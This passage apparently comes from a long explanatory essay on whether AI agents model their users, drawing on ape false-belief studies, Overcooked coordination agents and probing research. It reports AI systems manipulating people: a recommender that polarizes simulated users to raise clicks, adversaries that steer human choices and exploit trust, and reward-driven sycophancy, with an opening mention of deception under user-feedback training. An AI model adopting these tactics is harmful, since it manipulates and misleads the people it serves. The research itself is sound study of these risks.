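Results with chimpanzees are mixed. Karg and colleagues found that the chimpanzees used their own experience when competing for food, but not when following an experimenter's gaze.

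In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the goggles idea with a test of false belief. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a few minutes' experience of a cloth barrier. The cloth was opaque for 23 of the apes, while the other 24 could see through it from close up. The two barriers looked identical from a distance.

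All the apes then watched the same video. A man sees somebody in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. The costumed character moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point between the boxes for six seconds. An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during the reach. The man should believe the object is still in the first box if the barrier is opaque, but know it is gone if he can see through the barrier.

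Kano and colleagues scored each ape as

(time on first box − time on second box) / (time on first box + time on second box)

The apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked more towards the first box than the apes who knew the barrier as see-through. If experience of the barrier made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time (P = 0.033). The opaque group's preference for the first box was also statistically significant on its own (P = 0.019), while the see-through group had no clear preference.

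This is only moderately strong evidence. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, so they provided no score. A second measure, the box each ape looked at first, showed no difference between the groups (P = 0.46). Doubling the first P-value to account for the two measures raises it to 0.066. Kano and colleagues reply that total looking time has been the more consistent measure in other studies. Attempts to repeat this version of the false-belief test with humans have mostly failed, although the result for apes agrees with the team's earlier work.

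A behaviour rule could explain even a much clearer result. The apes might have learned only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and combined this with the rule that people look for things where they last had a clear line of sight to them. But both barriers put cloth between the man's eyes and the boxes, so the rule fits the results only if a clear line of sight can pass through a transparent object. In a note to *Animal mindreading* (2015), Heyes distinguishes this kind of line from one with nothing in the way. The apes could have learned that the cloth was transparent only by looking through it, and a rule that cover such lines comes close to a concept of seeing. Still, Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the experiment Povinelli and Vonk propose is open to their own objection.

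Another possibility is what the psychologist Apperly and the philosopher Butterfill call minimal mind reading. An animal might track where somebody last encountered an object and expect him to look there, without representing beliefs in general. Its predictions would fail when somebody is mistaken about *what* an object is. Suppose a customer loves a jacket in a photograph but has ruled out "the Fjord", without realizing it is the same jacket. An assistant that only tracks which products she has seen would not understand why she keeps asking about one and refusing the other.

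The goggles test can also miss real understanding. *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection* (1998), a commentary on Heyes's proposal, points out that the test shows only whether an animal projects its own experience onto others. This limitation is serious for AI because an AI sales assistant has never worn goggles or wanted a jacket, so any model it has of customers may have come entirely from watching them.

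Part of the dispute may be about definitions rather than experimental results. Buckner notes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that the participants don't agree on what counts as representing something. Level 4 avoids some of this difficulty because its definition requires a particular organization and transfer to new situations, and testers can look for both.

### Transfer tests for machines

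A machine version of the goggles test could use two new page layouts with arbitrary names, Teal and Amber. Before any customer visits them, the assistant opens pages in both and finds that Teal displays stock labels and Amber doesn't. Then a fault labels an available jacket as sold out. The assistant knows the true stock and which layout each customer has, but can't see the customer's screen. If it immediately tells Teal customers that the jacket is available, and doesn't tell Amber customers, it has worked out who is likely to be misinformed. The engineers must stop the assistant from learning during the test, or judge it only on the first few customers, because otherwise it could learn from purchases which customers to tell.

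A sceptic could say the assistant succeeded by learning the rule "customers react to whatever their page displays". The testers could then add two Teal customers, one who has already read in the chat that the label is wrong and one who came only for socks. An assistant that represents beliefs and desires should leave both alone. The sceptic can add a clause to the rule for each new case, but only after seeing how the assistant handles it. If the assistant handles enough new combinations without further training, it has the transfer that level 4 requires, whatever the sceptic calls the mechanism.

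Researchers often test language models with written stories from child psychology. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes a version of the Sally-Anne test in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away. This story and its answer may appear many times in a language model's training text, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has a model of minds. A transfer test changes a detail so that the correct answer reverses. For example, if the box and basket are made of glass, Sally can see the marble in the box as soon as she returns.

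Tomer Ullman reported results of this kind in 2023. In one of his stories, a transparent plastic bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still answered that somebody who finds the bag believes it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 is far less capable than the models of 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about them, but the method is still useful.

Scoring affects what such a test can show. Suppose a benchmark has 100 ordinary stories and a version of each with glass containers. A model that always answers "basket" gets half of the 200 questions right. If the testers give credit only when both answers in a pair are right, that model scores zero, while one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

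A model may fail an altered story because it overlooked the word "glass", even if it reasons well about beliefs. Success is also hard to interpret once the altered stories are public, because later models may train on them. And a language model that answers questions about Sally correctly might still ignore customers' beliefs when selling them jackets. Tests of an agent trained on sales should therefore cover how it acts with customers as well as how it answers questions.

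### Reading and changing what is inside

Researchers can use probes, like those Yamin and colleagues trained on their agents' memories, to look for a model of minds without waiting for behaviour that would reveal one. They train the probes on records of customers whose type or belief they have already labelled.

A shop can't observe whether a customer believes that a jacket has sold out, so it has to ask her or infer the belief from her situation. Most customers believe the jacket's stock label, so a probe that only detects the label in the network's activity will appear to detect beliefs. To tell the two apart, researchers need customers whose beliefs differ from the label, such as those who have learned in the chat that it is wrong.

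The information may also have no effect on what the agent does. If the assistant's network receives each visitor's browser language in its input, a probe might recover the language almost perfectly from the network's activity, even when the language never affects which message the assistant sends.

The probe can also compute what researchers credit to the agent. Richens and colleagues warn that when researchers supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. A powerful enough probe could infer a customer's likely belief from her raw clicks alone. Researchers can check this by training the same probe on the clicks alone, and on the activity of an untrained copy of the network. If the probe is 90% accurate on both of these and on the trained agent's activity, it provides no evidence that training gave the agent a model. Keeping the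 probe simple also limits how much it can compute for itself.

Interventions test whether the agent uses the information. Once a probe has found a pattern of activity that distinguishes worriers from bargain hunters, researchers can replace a bargain hunter's pattern with a worrier's, leave the page unchanged, and see whether the assistant now shows reviews. Pfungst ran a similar test from the outside when he deliberately moved his head to make Hans stop at a number he had chosen.

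A change in behaviour shows that the pattern matters but doesn't establish what it represents. It might represent "this visitor is a worrier" or just be a switch for "show reviews". If it represents a worrier, the same change should also make the assistant mention free returns and help with sizes. To test for beliefs, researchers could change the pattern for "thinks the jacket has sold out" while the assistant serves several kinds of customer. If the pattern represents that belief, the assistant should correct customers who want the jacket but treat those who want socks much as before. If it instead announces the stock level to everybody, the pattern is probably only a switch.

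Richens and colleagues raise a further problem with interventions. Researchers count a pattern as part of a world model if, when they change it, the agent's behaviour adapts as though the world itself had changed. But the 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that an agent which adapts well to enough changes must already have a causal model. Assuming such adaptation to prove that the agent has a model is therefore circular.

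The warning is right about that assumption, but researchers don't have to make it. They can make the change without predicting whether the assistant will adapt, then count how often it does. But they must still decide in advance which new behaviour would be appropriate, and for that they rely on their own ideas about what worriers want. If the assistant has learned an effective but unfamiliar way of dealing with worriers, they may mistake it for a failure.

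### Inferring predictions from choices

Researchers can also recover a network's predictions from its choices, without examining its interior, as with the winter and summer banners. Richens and colleagues point out that this requires no labels or access to the weights, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial agent whose weights are secret. However, the agent must accept many different goals or face decisions at many different costs, like the assistant with the fabric samples.

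The method can underestimate what an agent has learned. If an assistant has accurate predictions about its customers but makes mistakes when it uses those predictions to plan, its choices won't reliably reveal them, though a probe might.

The opposite mistake is to infer beliefs from choices too freely. *Representation theorems*, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts *as if* maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts entirely at random. The method with the banners avoids this mistake because it recovers the true probabilities to within a known error, which is possible only if the agent is competent.

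But an assistant might have a detailed model of its customers that is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model of the world, if its choices are nearly the best according to that model. This version is useful for finding an agent's mistakes about people, but it can't show that the agent has a model, because it assumes the agent has one.

### Which tests support which level

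To test for a response regularity (level 1), it is enough to change a cue while keeping everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes too, as Pfungst did. If it does, the agent uses the regularity, but it may also use something more sophisticated.

The simplest test for a user-type representation (level 2) is to give two customers identical screens but different histories. If the assistant reliably treats them differently, and the testers have ruled out every other cue that could distinguish the customers, its internal state must differ between the two cases. A probe can help locate the difference, and an intervention can confirm that the assistant uses it.

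A predictive response model (level 3) takes more evidence to establish, because a probe that identifies a customer's type or current mood describes her only as she is now. The probe has to recover how she would later react to several different actions, including ones the assistant doesn't take. An agent's choices across many long goals or many costs can support level 3 without a probe, if the agent is competent enough for the numbers recovered from those choices to be accurate.

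No single test is enough to show that a system has a mental-state model (level 4). The most important evidence is transfer to new combinations of what people have seen and what they want, and mistakes about identity, like the customer's about the Fjord, are a particularly demanding case. Interventions can add evidence about how the system is organized internally if changing a represented belief has different effects depending on what the customer wants. Even a very accurate probe for beliefs can't establish level 4 on its own, and neither can a high score on familiar stories or a long record of sales.

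## Experiments with small agents trained from reward alone

Small agents start with random weights, which contain no information about people, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about people before their first reward. Any information a small agent later holds about a partner must come from training or from what it has just observed. Many of these experiments use Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver.

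### A partner of unknown speed

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used model-free learning to train an agent to cook with computer-controlled partners. Cooking involves two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each partner waits a fixed number of steps between moves, with a separate number for each job. For example, a partner with waiting times of 1 and 9 steps is quick at preparing and very slow at serving. During training, both times came from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, giving 36 kinds of partner. The agent couldn't see these times, but it could choose at every step which job its partner did.

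The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state (here 128 numbers) from each step to the next and updates it with each observation. Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't train any part of the network to predict or describe the partner. They rewarded the agent only for delivered soup, apart from early bonuses for putting onions in the pot and starting to cook.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested the agent with partners whose waiting times were each 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10, so most of the combinations were new to it. It delivered more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with only one partner. Its partners also spent more time on the job they were faster at. For each kitchen and type of agent, they kept the best of five training runs, so the results show what reward can produce but not how reliably.

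In a further test, the partner was replaced halfway through the game by one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change, and the new partner spent most of its time on the other job. During training, about half the games had included a change of partner at an unpredictable time, so the agent couldn't have simply learned to switch jobs at the halfway point.

### What the agent's memory contained

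Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained probes to predict a partner's speed at each job from an agent's memory. They used games in five kitchens with 46 partners, according to the main text, but the appendix mentions 24 partners and the listed waiting times allow only 25 combinations. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agents watched their partners work, and rose most for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their jobs.

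Accuracy was lowest for an agent that had met the same variety of partners but couldn't assign their jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent comes to model its partner when it can influence what the partner does. This agrees with the theorem of Yamin and colleagues, which requires an agent's memory to distinguish cases only when they call for different actions.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. The agent trained with a single partner encountered only one speed, so it was never rewarded for telling speeds apart. Yet its memory held more information about partners' speeds than the memory of the agent that trained with all the partners but couldn't assign jobs.

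A likely reason is that a recurrent network retains some information about whatever it observes, useful or not. A slow partner leaves the pot empty for longer, and the network's activity may reflect this even if the agent never acts on it. The two agents could also observe different things. The one that couldn't assign jobs apparently saw its partner do one job in the first half of the game and the other in the second half, so it had no evidence about the partner's speed at the second job until the switch. The single-partner agent could move its partner between jobs at any time.

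A fairer comparison is between the two agents that could assign jobs. The one trained with varied partners had more information about its partner in its memory. But when an agent assigns jobs well, its own work also depends on its partner, so a probe might decode the partner's speed from traces of the agent's own recent work.

The probes have two further weaknesses. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained them on 16 games with each partner and tested them on 4 other games with the same partner, so their accuracy doesn't show that they could predict a new partner's speed. They also used random numbers as the baseline, which is easier to beat than an untrained copy of the network, because the untrained copy would still carry some information about the partner's movements.

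The agent's job assignments are therefore better evidence than the probes. The agent gave different partners different jobs and changed the assignment when the partner changed, which supports a user-type representation (level 2). If its memory accurately recorded both speeds, someone could also use it to predict how much the partner would get done in either job, which would make it a very simple predictive response model (level 3). The experiment can't reveal a mental-state model (level 4), because the partners are scripts that differ in two speeds and have no beliefs to represent.

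Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest copying the agent's memory from the end of one game into the start of another game with the same partner. If the memory guides the assignments, the agent should give the partner the right job immediately. Copying in the memory of a game with the opposite kind of partner would be a better test, because it should make the agent choose the wrong job.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent originally waited two steps between moves. In an appendix, they report that when they made it faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's speeds, presumably because it could do so much of the work itself that assigning its partner badly hardly mattered. This result matters for the claim that capability forces an agent to model people.

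### Cooks that couldn't see their partner

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues restricted the agent's view to its own square, the direction it was facing and whatever it was carrying. Its partner only prepared ingredients, and its competence varied because it took random actions some of the time. Agents that had trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game. Recurrent agents trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

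Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that these "blind" agents developed internal representations of their partners, but they infer this from the agents' scores rather than from a probe. Much of the gap between 9.43 and 1.08 may be unrelated to partners, because an agent that can't see the pot needs memory just to know how many onions it has added and whether a soup is cooking.

The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, since both agents had memory. However, the six test partners acted randomly either at most 10% of the time or at least 90% of the time. To tell the useful partners from the useless ones, an agent only has to remember whether there was soup in the pot when it last went to collect some. If there wasn't, it can start fetching onions itself. That memory is a representation of user type only in the weakest sense.

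The blind agents also had no jobs to assign, since their partner did only one job. So an agent can benefit from adapting to its partner even without direct control over the partner, as long as its own best action depends on who the partner is.

### Cooking with real people

Human partners make mistakes, have their own habits and adapt to the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies whether an agent cooperates better with people if its training includes a model of human play.

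The usual alternative is *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play works well for games like Go, where an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes hurt both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose a branch of the game worth 8 points if its partner then plays perfectly, but only 1 point, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake.

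Researchers recorded roughly 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players. The network, called the clone, takes the current situation and outputs the probability of each move a person might make. They then trained an agent by model-free learning with the clone as its partner.

Sixty people each played with the agent trained with the clone, a self-play agent, or an agent trained with a population of other agents. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than either of the others (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population training). It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two, where the clone imitated human play poorly.

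Carroll and colleagues also report that in a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually kept walking in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone usually adapted to the person's route when it was carrying onions. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one.

The agent was trained with a model of human play, but the finished agent didn't contain that model. Its network had no recurrent memory, so it couldn't store anything about a particular player. It could give way to a person because it saw her coming. Response regularities (level 1) were therefore enough to make it a better partner for real people than the agents trained without human data.

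The clone was much less useful to an agent that planned with it. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that used the clone to predict its partner's moves, and tested it with a second clone, trained on different games. The planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner. It did well when they gave it an exact model of its partner. The model-free agent had trained with the same imperfect clone that the planner used, but still cooperated well with the second one. So an explicit model of people can hurt an agent that relies on it too literally.

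### Variety instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues mention a rival explanation for their result. The clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes the agent to a wider range of situations. This variety may have helped the agent, and the clone's resemblance to people may not have mattered. They think this is unlikely, partly because population training is also supposed to provide variety and did not solve the problem.

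*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gave this explanation much more support. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners separately by self-play and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Partners trained separately settle on different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled players. Strouse and colleagues then trained a new agent to cooperate with all 96 versions. These versions no longer learned, so the agent had to adapt to them.

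The agent and a model trained to imitate human players delivered an average of 10.6 soups together. When Strouse and colleagues trained the agent with only the 32 expert partners, leaving out their untrained and half-trained versions, the average fell to 4.7. With untrained partners, the same change reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Training with clumsy partners as well as experts therefore helped the agent cooperate much better.

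Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people to play with the agents. Their agent scored significantly higher with people than one trained with a clone, and the participants strongly preferred it. He (2021), summarizing the study for the news site Synced, reports that the agent's choice of cooking pots was also the closest to people's, although it had not trained on human games.

So an agent doesn't need a model of people, even during training, to cooperate with them fairly well. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and trained the clone on half of that data, so the comparison doesn't show that human data is less useful in general. Their new agent also had a recurrent memory, so it may have learned to tell kinds of partner apart, but its score alone doesn't show whether it did.

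The method also depends on choosing training partners that differ in the right ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where a player might reasonably dislike onions and use only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse's method ignored this preference and added onions to the tomatoes, which made worthless soup. Its training partners had varied in skill and habit, but all had been learning to make the soups that scored best. The paper therefore recommends adding partners with different preferences, even preferences that lower the score. To choose these partners, engineers must already have some idea of what people prefer, so the training relies on the engineers' assumptions about human psychology.

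*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains its agent, CoMeDi, with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The result is only narrowly significant and comes from a small study of one kitchen, but it shows again that variety among artificial partners can do much to prepare an agent for human ones.

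Other researchers explicitly train agents to model their partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds a network to an Overcooked agent. The network learns to recognize intentions from a fixed list, such as the intention to pick up an onion, using correct labels supplied by the game. *ToM2Vec* (2026) trains language-model agents to produce internal vectors that match those of a partner, and finds that this also helps with partner models not used in training. Neither result shows whether reward alone would have had the same effect.

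### A recommender that polarizes its users

In Overcooked, the agent is rewarded for soup, not for how its human partner reacts. It loses no reward by irritating a partner who keeps carrying onions, whereas a shop's assistant may lose a sale if it irritates a customer. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained an agent on users' reactions, although the users were simulated.

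The agent recommends 30 political posts, one at a time, to each of five simulated users and gets one point per click. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the users differ in how likely they are to click on each kind. For example, the "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a rule for how users change. When a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on *left-wing* posts in future usually rises, up to 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. The rule simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

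The agent learned by *Q-learning*, a model-free method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. It saw only six numbers: how many posts it had recommended from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked on. The agent can't tell from these counts why anyone clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The agent can't tell them apart, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

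For users with left-wing or right-wing views, the agent learned a policy with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed her views. In the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing posts, although she rarely clicked on them. It then spent the second half recommending left-wing posts, which she was now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. It couldn't change the centrist user's preferences, so it recommended what he already liked.

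To see why this gets more clicks, suppose that each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. If the agent starts with four left-wing and four centrist posts, it gets about 2 clicks. Seven right-wing posts then bring only 0.7 clicks but raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to the maximum of 75%. The last 15 posts, all left-wing, bring about 11.3 clicks, for a total of 14. An agent that recommended 30 left-wing posts would get 12.

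The agent needs only a table that lists the expected reward of each kind of post for each set of counts, whereas a person who treated somebody this way would probably have a theory about how political anger works. The table is large, with about 1.6 million possible sets of counts before the last recommendation, but its entries are response regularities (level 1). The policy treats left-wing and right-wing users differently because the counts that the engineers supply are different, so the agent doesn't need an internal representation of user type. The table also doesn't predict what a user will believe or click on next.

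The policy also worked as intended on four simulated users that were not part of the agent's training, including one with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 5% chance for each of the others. A mental-state model must transfer to new situations, but the policy's success here has a simpler explanation. The new users produced click counts much like those in training, so the same table entries applied to them. The rule for how users became polarized also stayed the same. A better test would change that rule, for instance so that opposing posts made users more moderate.

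Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the agent with a simple baseline that recommends random posts for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per post. The baseline earned similar rewards, and it also polarizes users a little, by accident. In the example with a factor of 1.1, its ten random posts include about three right-wing ones, which raise the strong left user's chance of clicking to roughly 55%, and it ends up with about 13 clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy although a much less manipulative one earned almost as much.

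Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its users' changeability if it would have learned a different policy in a world where its recommendations didn't change their preferences. The most direct test would be to remove the polarization rule, retrain the agent and compare the policies. They rely instead on the three phases and on the agent's different treatment of the centrist. That evidence is fairly convincing, because without the rule there would be little reason to keep recommending posts that a user rarely clicks on. But the experiment shows only that an agent trained on reward can learn to exploit a weakness in its simulated users, not that real users have that weakness.

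### Steering real people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a recurrent network to predict the choices people make in a simple task. They then trained an agent, which they call the adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a chosen goal. Finally, they tested the adversary on real participants.

In one task, participants repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, then saw a smiling face if they had won a reward and a sad face if they had not. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. But it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't assign more rewards to the target.

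The network had learned from the choices of 484 people. When the adversary faced 157 new participants, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if equal rewards led to equal choices. The adversary had reached 76.4% with the simulated person. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare the adversary with a simple hand-made schedule, such as rewarding the target early and the other square late, so it is unclear how much of the effect required a detailed model of human choice.

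The adversary mainly worked by assigning rewards to the other square when the person was about to choose the target. These rewards counted towards the required 25, but the person never saw them. When simulated people strayed to the other square, the adversary briefly assigned rewards to the target more often. If they tended to return to the target after the other square gave them no reward, it assigned a reward to the other square just after they had left it.

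These tactics depend on predicting the next choice, which the adversary could do because it received the network's internal state, updated after each of the participant's choices. The complete system therefore contained a predictive response model (level 3) of each participant, but only because the engineers had supplied one. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to steer a Q-learning program, which chose the target 73.4% of the time. The simulated person chose the target only 58.1% of the time against that adversary, and the program chose it only 55.2% of the time against the adversary trained on human choices. Each adversary had learned tactics suited to its own kind of target rather than a general method.

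The models of people were very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, lists ten recurrent cells in the network for the task with the squares and only three in the network for a game about trust. Nobody trained these networks to represent beliefs or desires. They only had to predict choices in a single task, so their success doesn't suggest that they modeled mental states.

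A second task shows that even a predictive model can become unnecessary once training is over. Participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary decided when the rare symbols would appear, without any information about the person taking the test. It spread them out but put more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random. A model of human attention had helped to produce the schedule, but during the test the adversary needed only how far the task had gone and how many symbols of each kind had appeared.

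The trust game is closest to the shop with regular customers. In each of ten rounds, a participant receives 20 units of money and can invest some of it with the adversary. The investment triples, and the adversary decides how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

The profit-seeking and fair adversaries were both trained against the same three-cell model of human investors. The profit-seeking adversary repaid a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, and then sharply reduced its repayments. In the last round, when it had nothing to gain from further trust, it repaid nothing. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than the fair adversary earned from its 155. The fair adversary also built trust with generous early repayments, but used the larger investments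 to even out the earnings.

An internal number in the model that rises after generous repayments and predicts larger investments would behave much like trust. A shop could use it to predict when a customer would accept a higher price, but only if customers react to prices as investors react to repayments, and the network had no data from which to learn whether they do. Someone with an ordinary concept of trust could also guess that a cheated investor might warn her friends. This network couldn't predict that because the game gives her no way to warn anyone.

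Dezfouli and colleagues say they used a model because training the adversary directly on people would not have been feasible. The adversary for the squares trained for up to 900,000 iterations, while its 157 human participants made fewer than 16,000 choices in total if each made 100. This practical limit does not prove that steering people requires a model. A company with millions of visits could train an agent directly on real reactions, though whether that agent would develop a similar model of its own is an open question.

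## Experiments with language models trained on people's reactions

Unlike the small agents, a language model has already learned from a huge number of novels, complaints, advice columns and sales conversations before it receives any reward. Suppose an assistant built on such a model starts reassuring worried customers after a month of being rewarded for sales. The reward may have produced a representation of worry, or the model may already have learned one from the text, in which case the reward may only have linked it to reassurance that increases sales.

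Experiments with language models can therefore show what reward draws on, but not what it requires.

### How reward selects from what is already there

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually reward replies that people like and penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting version. In the ideal outcome, the probability of reply y to prompt x becomes

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

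where r is the expected reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop's assistant initially shows reviews to 10% of worriers and offers the other 90% a discount code. Worriers buy 24% of the time when shown reviews and 10% of the time when offered the code. With β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of showing reviews by e^(0.14/0.05), or about 16, so the assistant then shows them to about 65% of worriers. But if it never showed reviews before training, the formula keeps the probability of showing them at zero.

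*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves similar results about sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views even when they are wrong. Training on human preferences increases sycophancy if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. People do seem to reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

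A related idea is that a model learns from text to write as many different characters, and later training selects one of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this. It found that directions in a network's activity that correspond to character traits, taken from very early in text training, could still steer the behaviour of finished assistants. In the shop, reward might select an attentive salesperson whom the model could already imitate.

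However, the formula describes only the replies. Training changes weights that affect many replies at once, so it could also create, sharpen or damage representations of people.

### What language models represent about their users

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models what they assumed about the person who wrote a message. Many of the messages came from people describing a personal conflict and asking whether they were in the wrong. For these messages, the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers was "seeking validation". For general conversations, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

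Cheng and colleagues also had the models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as how much the user wanted emotional support or objectivity. They trained probes to predict these scores from the models' internal activity, then used the probes to shift that activity. Sycophancy changed in the expected direction for every dimension except objectivity, where shifting a model's activity towards "this user wants objectivity" made it more sycophantic.

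That exception makes the results harder to interpret. If the direction represented a desire for objectivity, the shift should have made the replies more candid. The other directions could represent what users want, but they could also just control how much the model agrees with them. People also found the models' verbal descriptions of users only moderately convincing. When annotators chose the most accurate of three descriptions of a user, they picked the one a model had ranked first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the difference was statistically significant for only two of the models.

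Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect more objective answers from an AI than from another person, even when they ask both the same question. They suggest models don't allow for this because the models learned from conversations between humans. If so, the assumption that users want validation came from that text. But all the models they studied had also been trained as assistants, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of that training.

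Earlier work focused on demographics. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models role-play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. Probes on the activity of Meta's assistant LLaMa2Chat-13B then identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text.

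Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that saw only short sequences in the conversations' text and nothing inside the network. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, and all the accuracies reported for the main probes fell within its margin of error. The role-playing models had written the conversations to reveal the attributes, so a representation of the user could add almost nothing. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies do not show whether the network has such a representation.

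The interventions are better evidence. Chen and colleagues shifted the network's activity towards contrasting types of user, such as users of high and low socioeconomic status, and had GPT-4 judge which reply suited which type. With the more effective set of probes, GPT-4 correctly matched 93% to 100% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They used 30 questions for each attribute, so each shift affected many different replies. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights before the intervention, but claimed there were no direct flights after a shift towards low socioeconomic status.

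This supports a user-type representation (level 2), though it may consist largely of stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports similar probes for other models. It also reports that both OLMo and Llama systematically miscalculated children's birth years and so treated the children as teenagers.

### What they represent about other people's beliefs

Knowing a customer's demographic group isn't the same as knowing what she believes about a jacket. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) tested whether models that process video represent the beliefs of a character in a simple grid world. A probe could read the character's beliefs from the activity of many attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input.

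This work follows *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), which gave false-belief stories to two small language models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes could separately read what the protagonist believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. The original results were biased towards the all-knowing reader's beliefs. A more powerful probe was more accurate, but such a probe may do some of the inference itself.

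The survey also reports that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant variations in the prompt, while representations of the all-knowing reader's view are fairly stable. So these models have some of the information that a mental-state model (level 4) would need, but perhaps not in a form that transfers reliably. These are also the beliefs of characters in stories rather than those of the user.

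### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four settings, using users' reactions as the reward. The model is a small assistant from Meta that had already gone through safety training.

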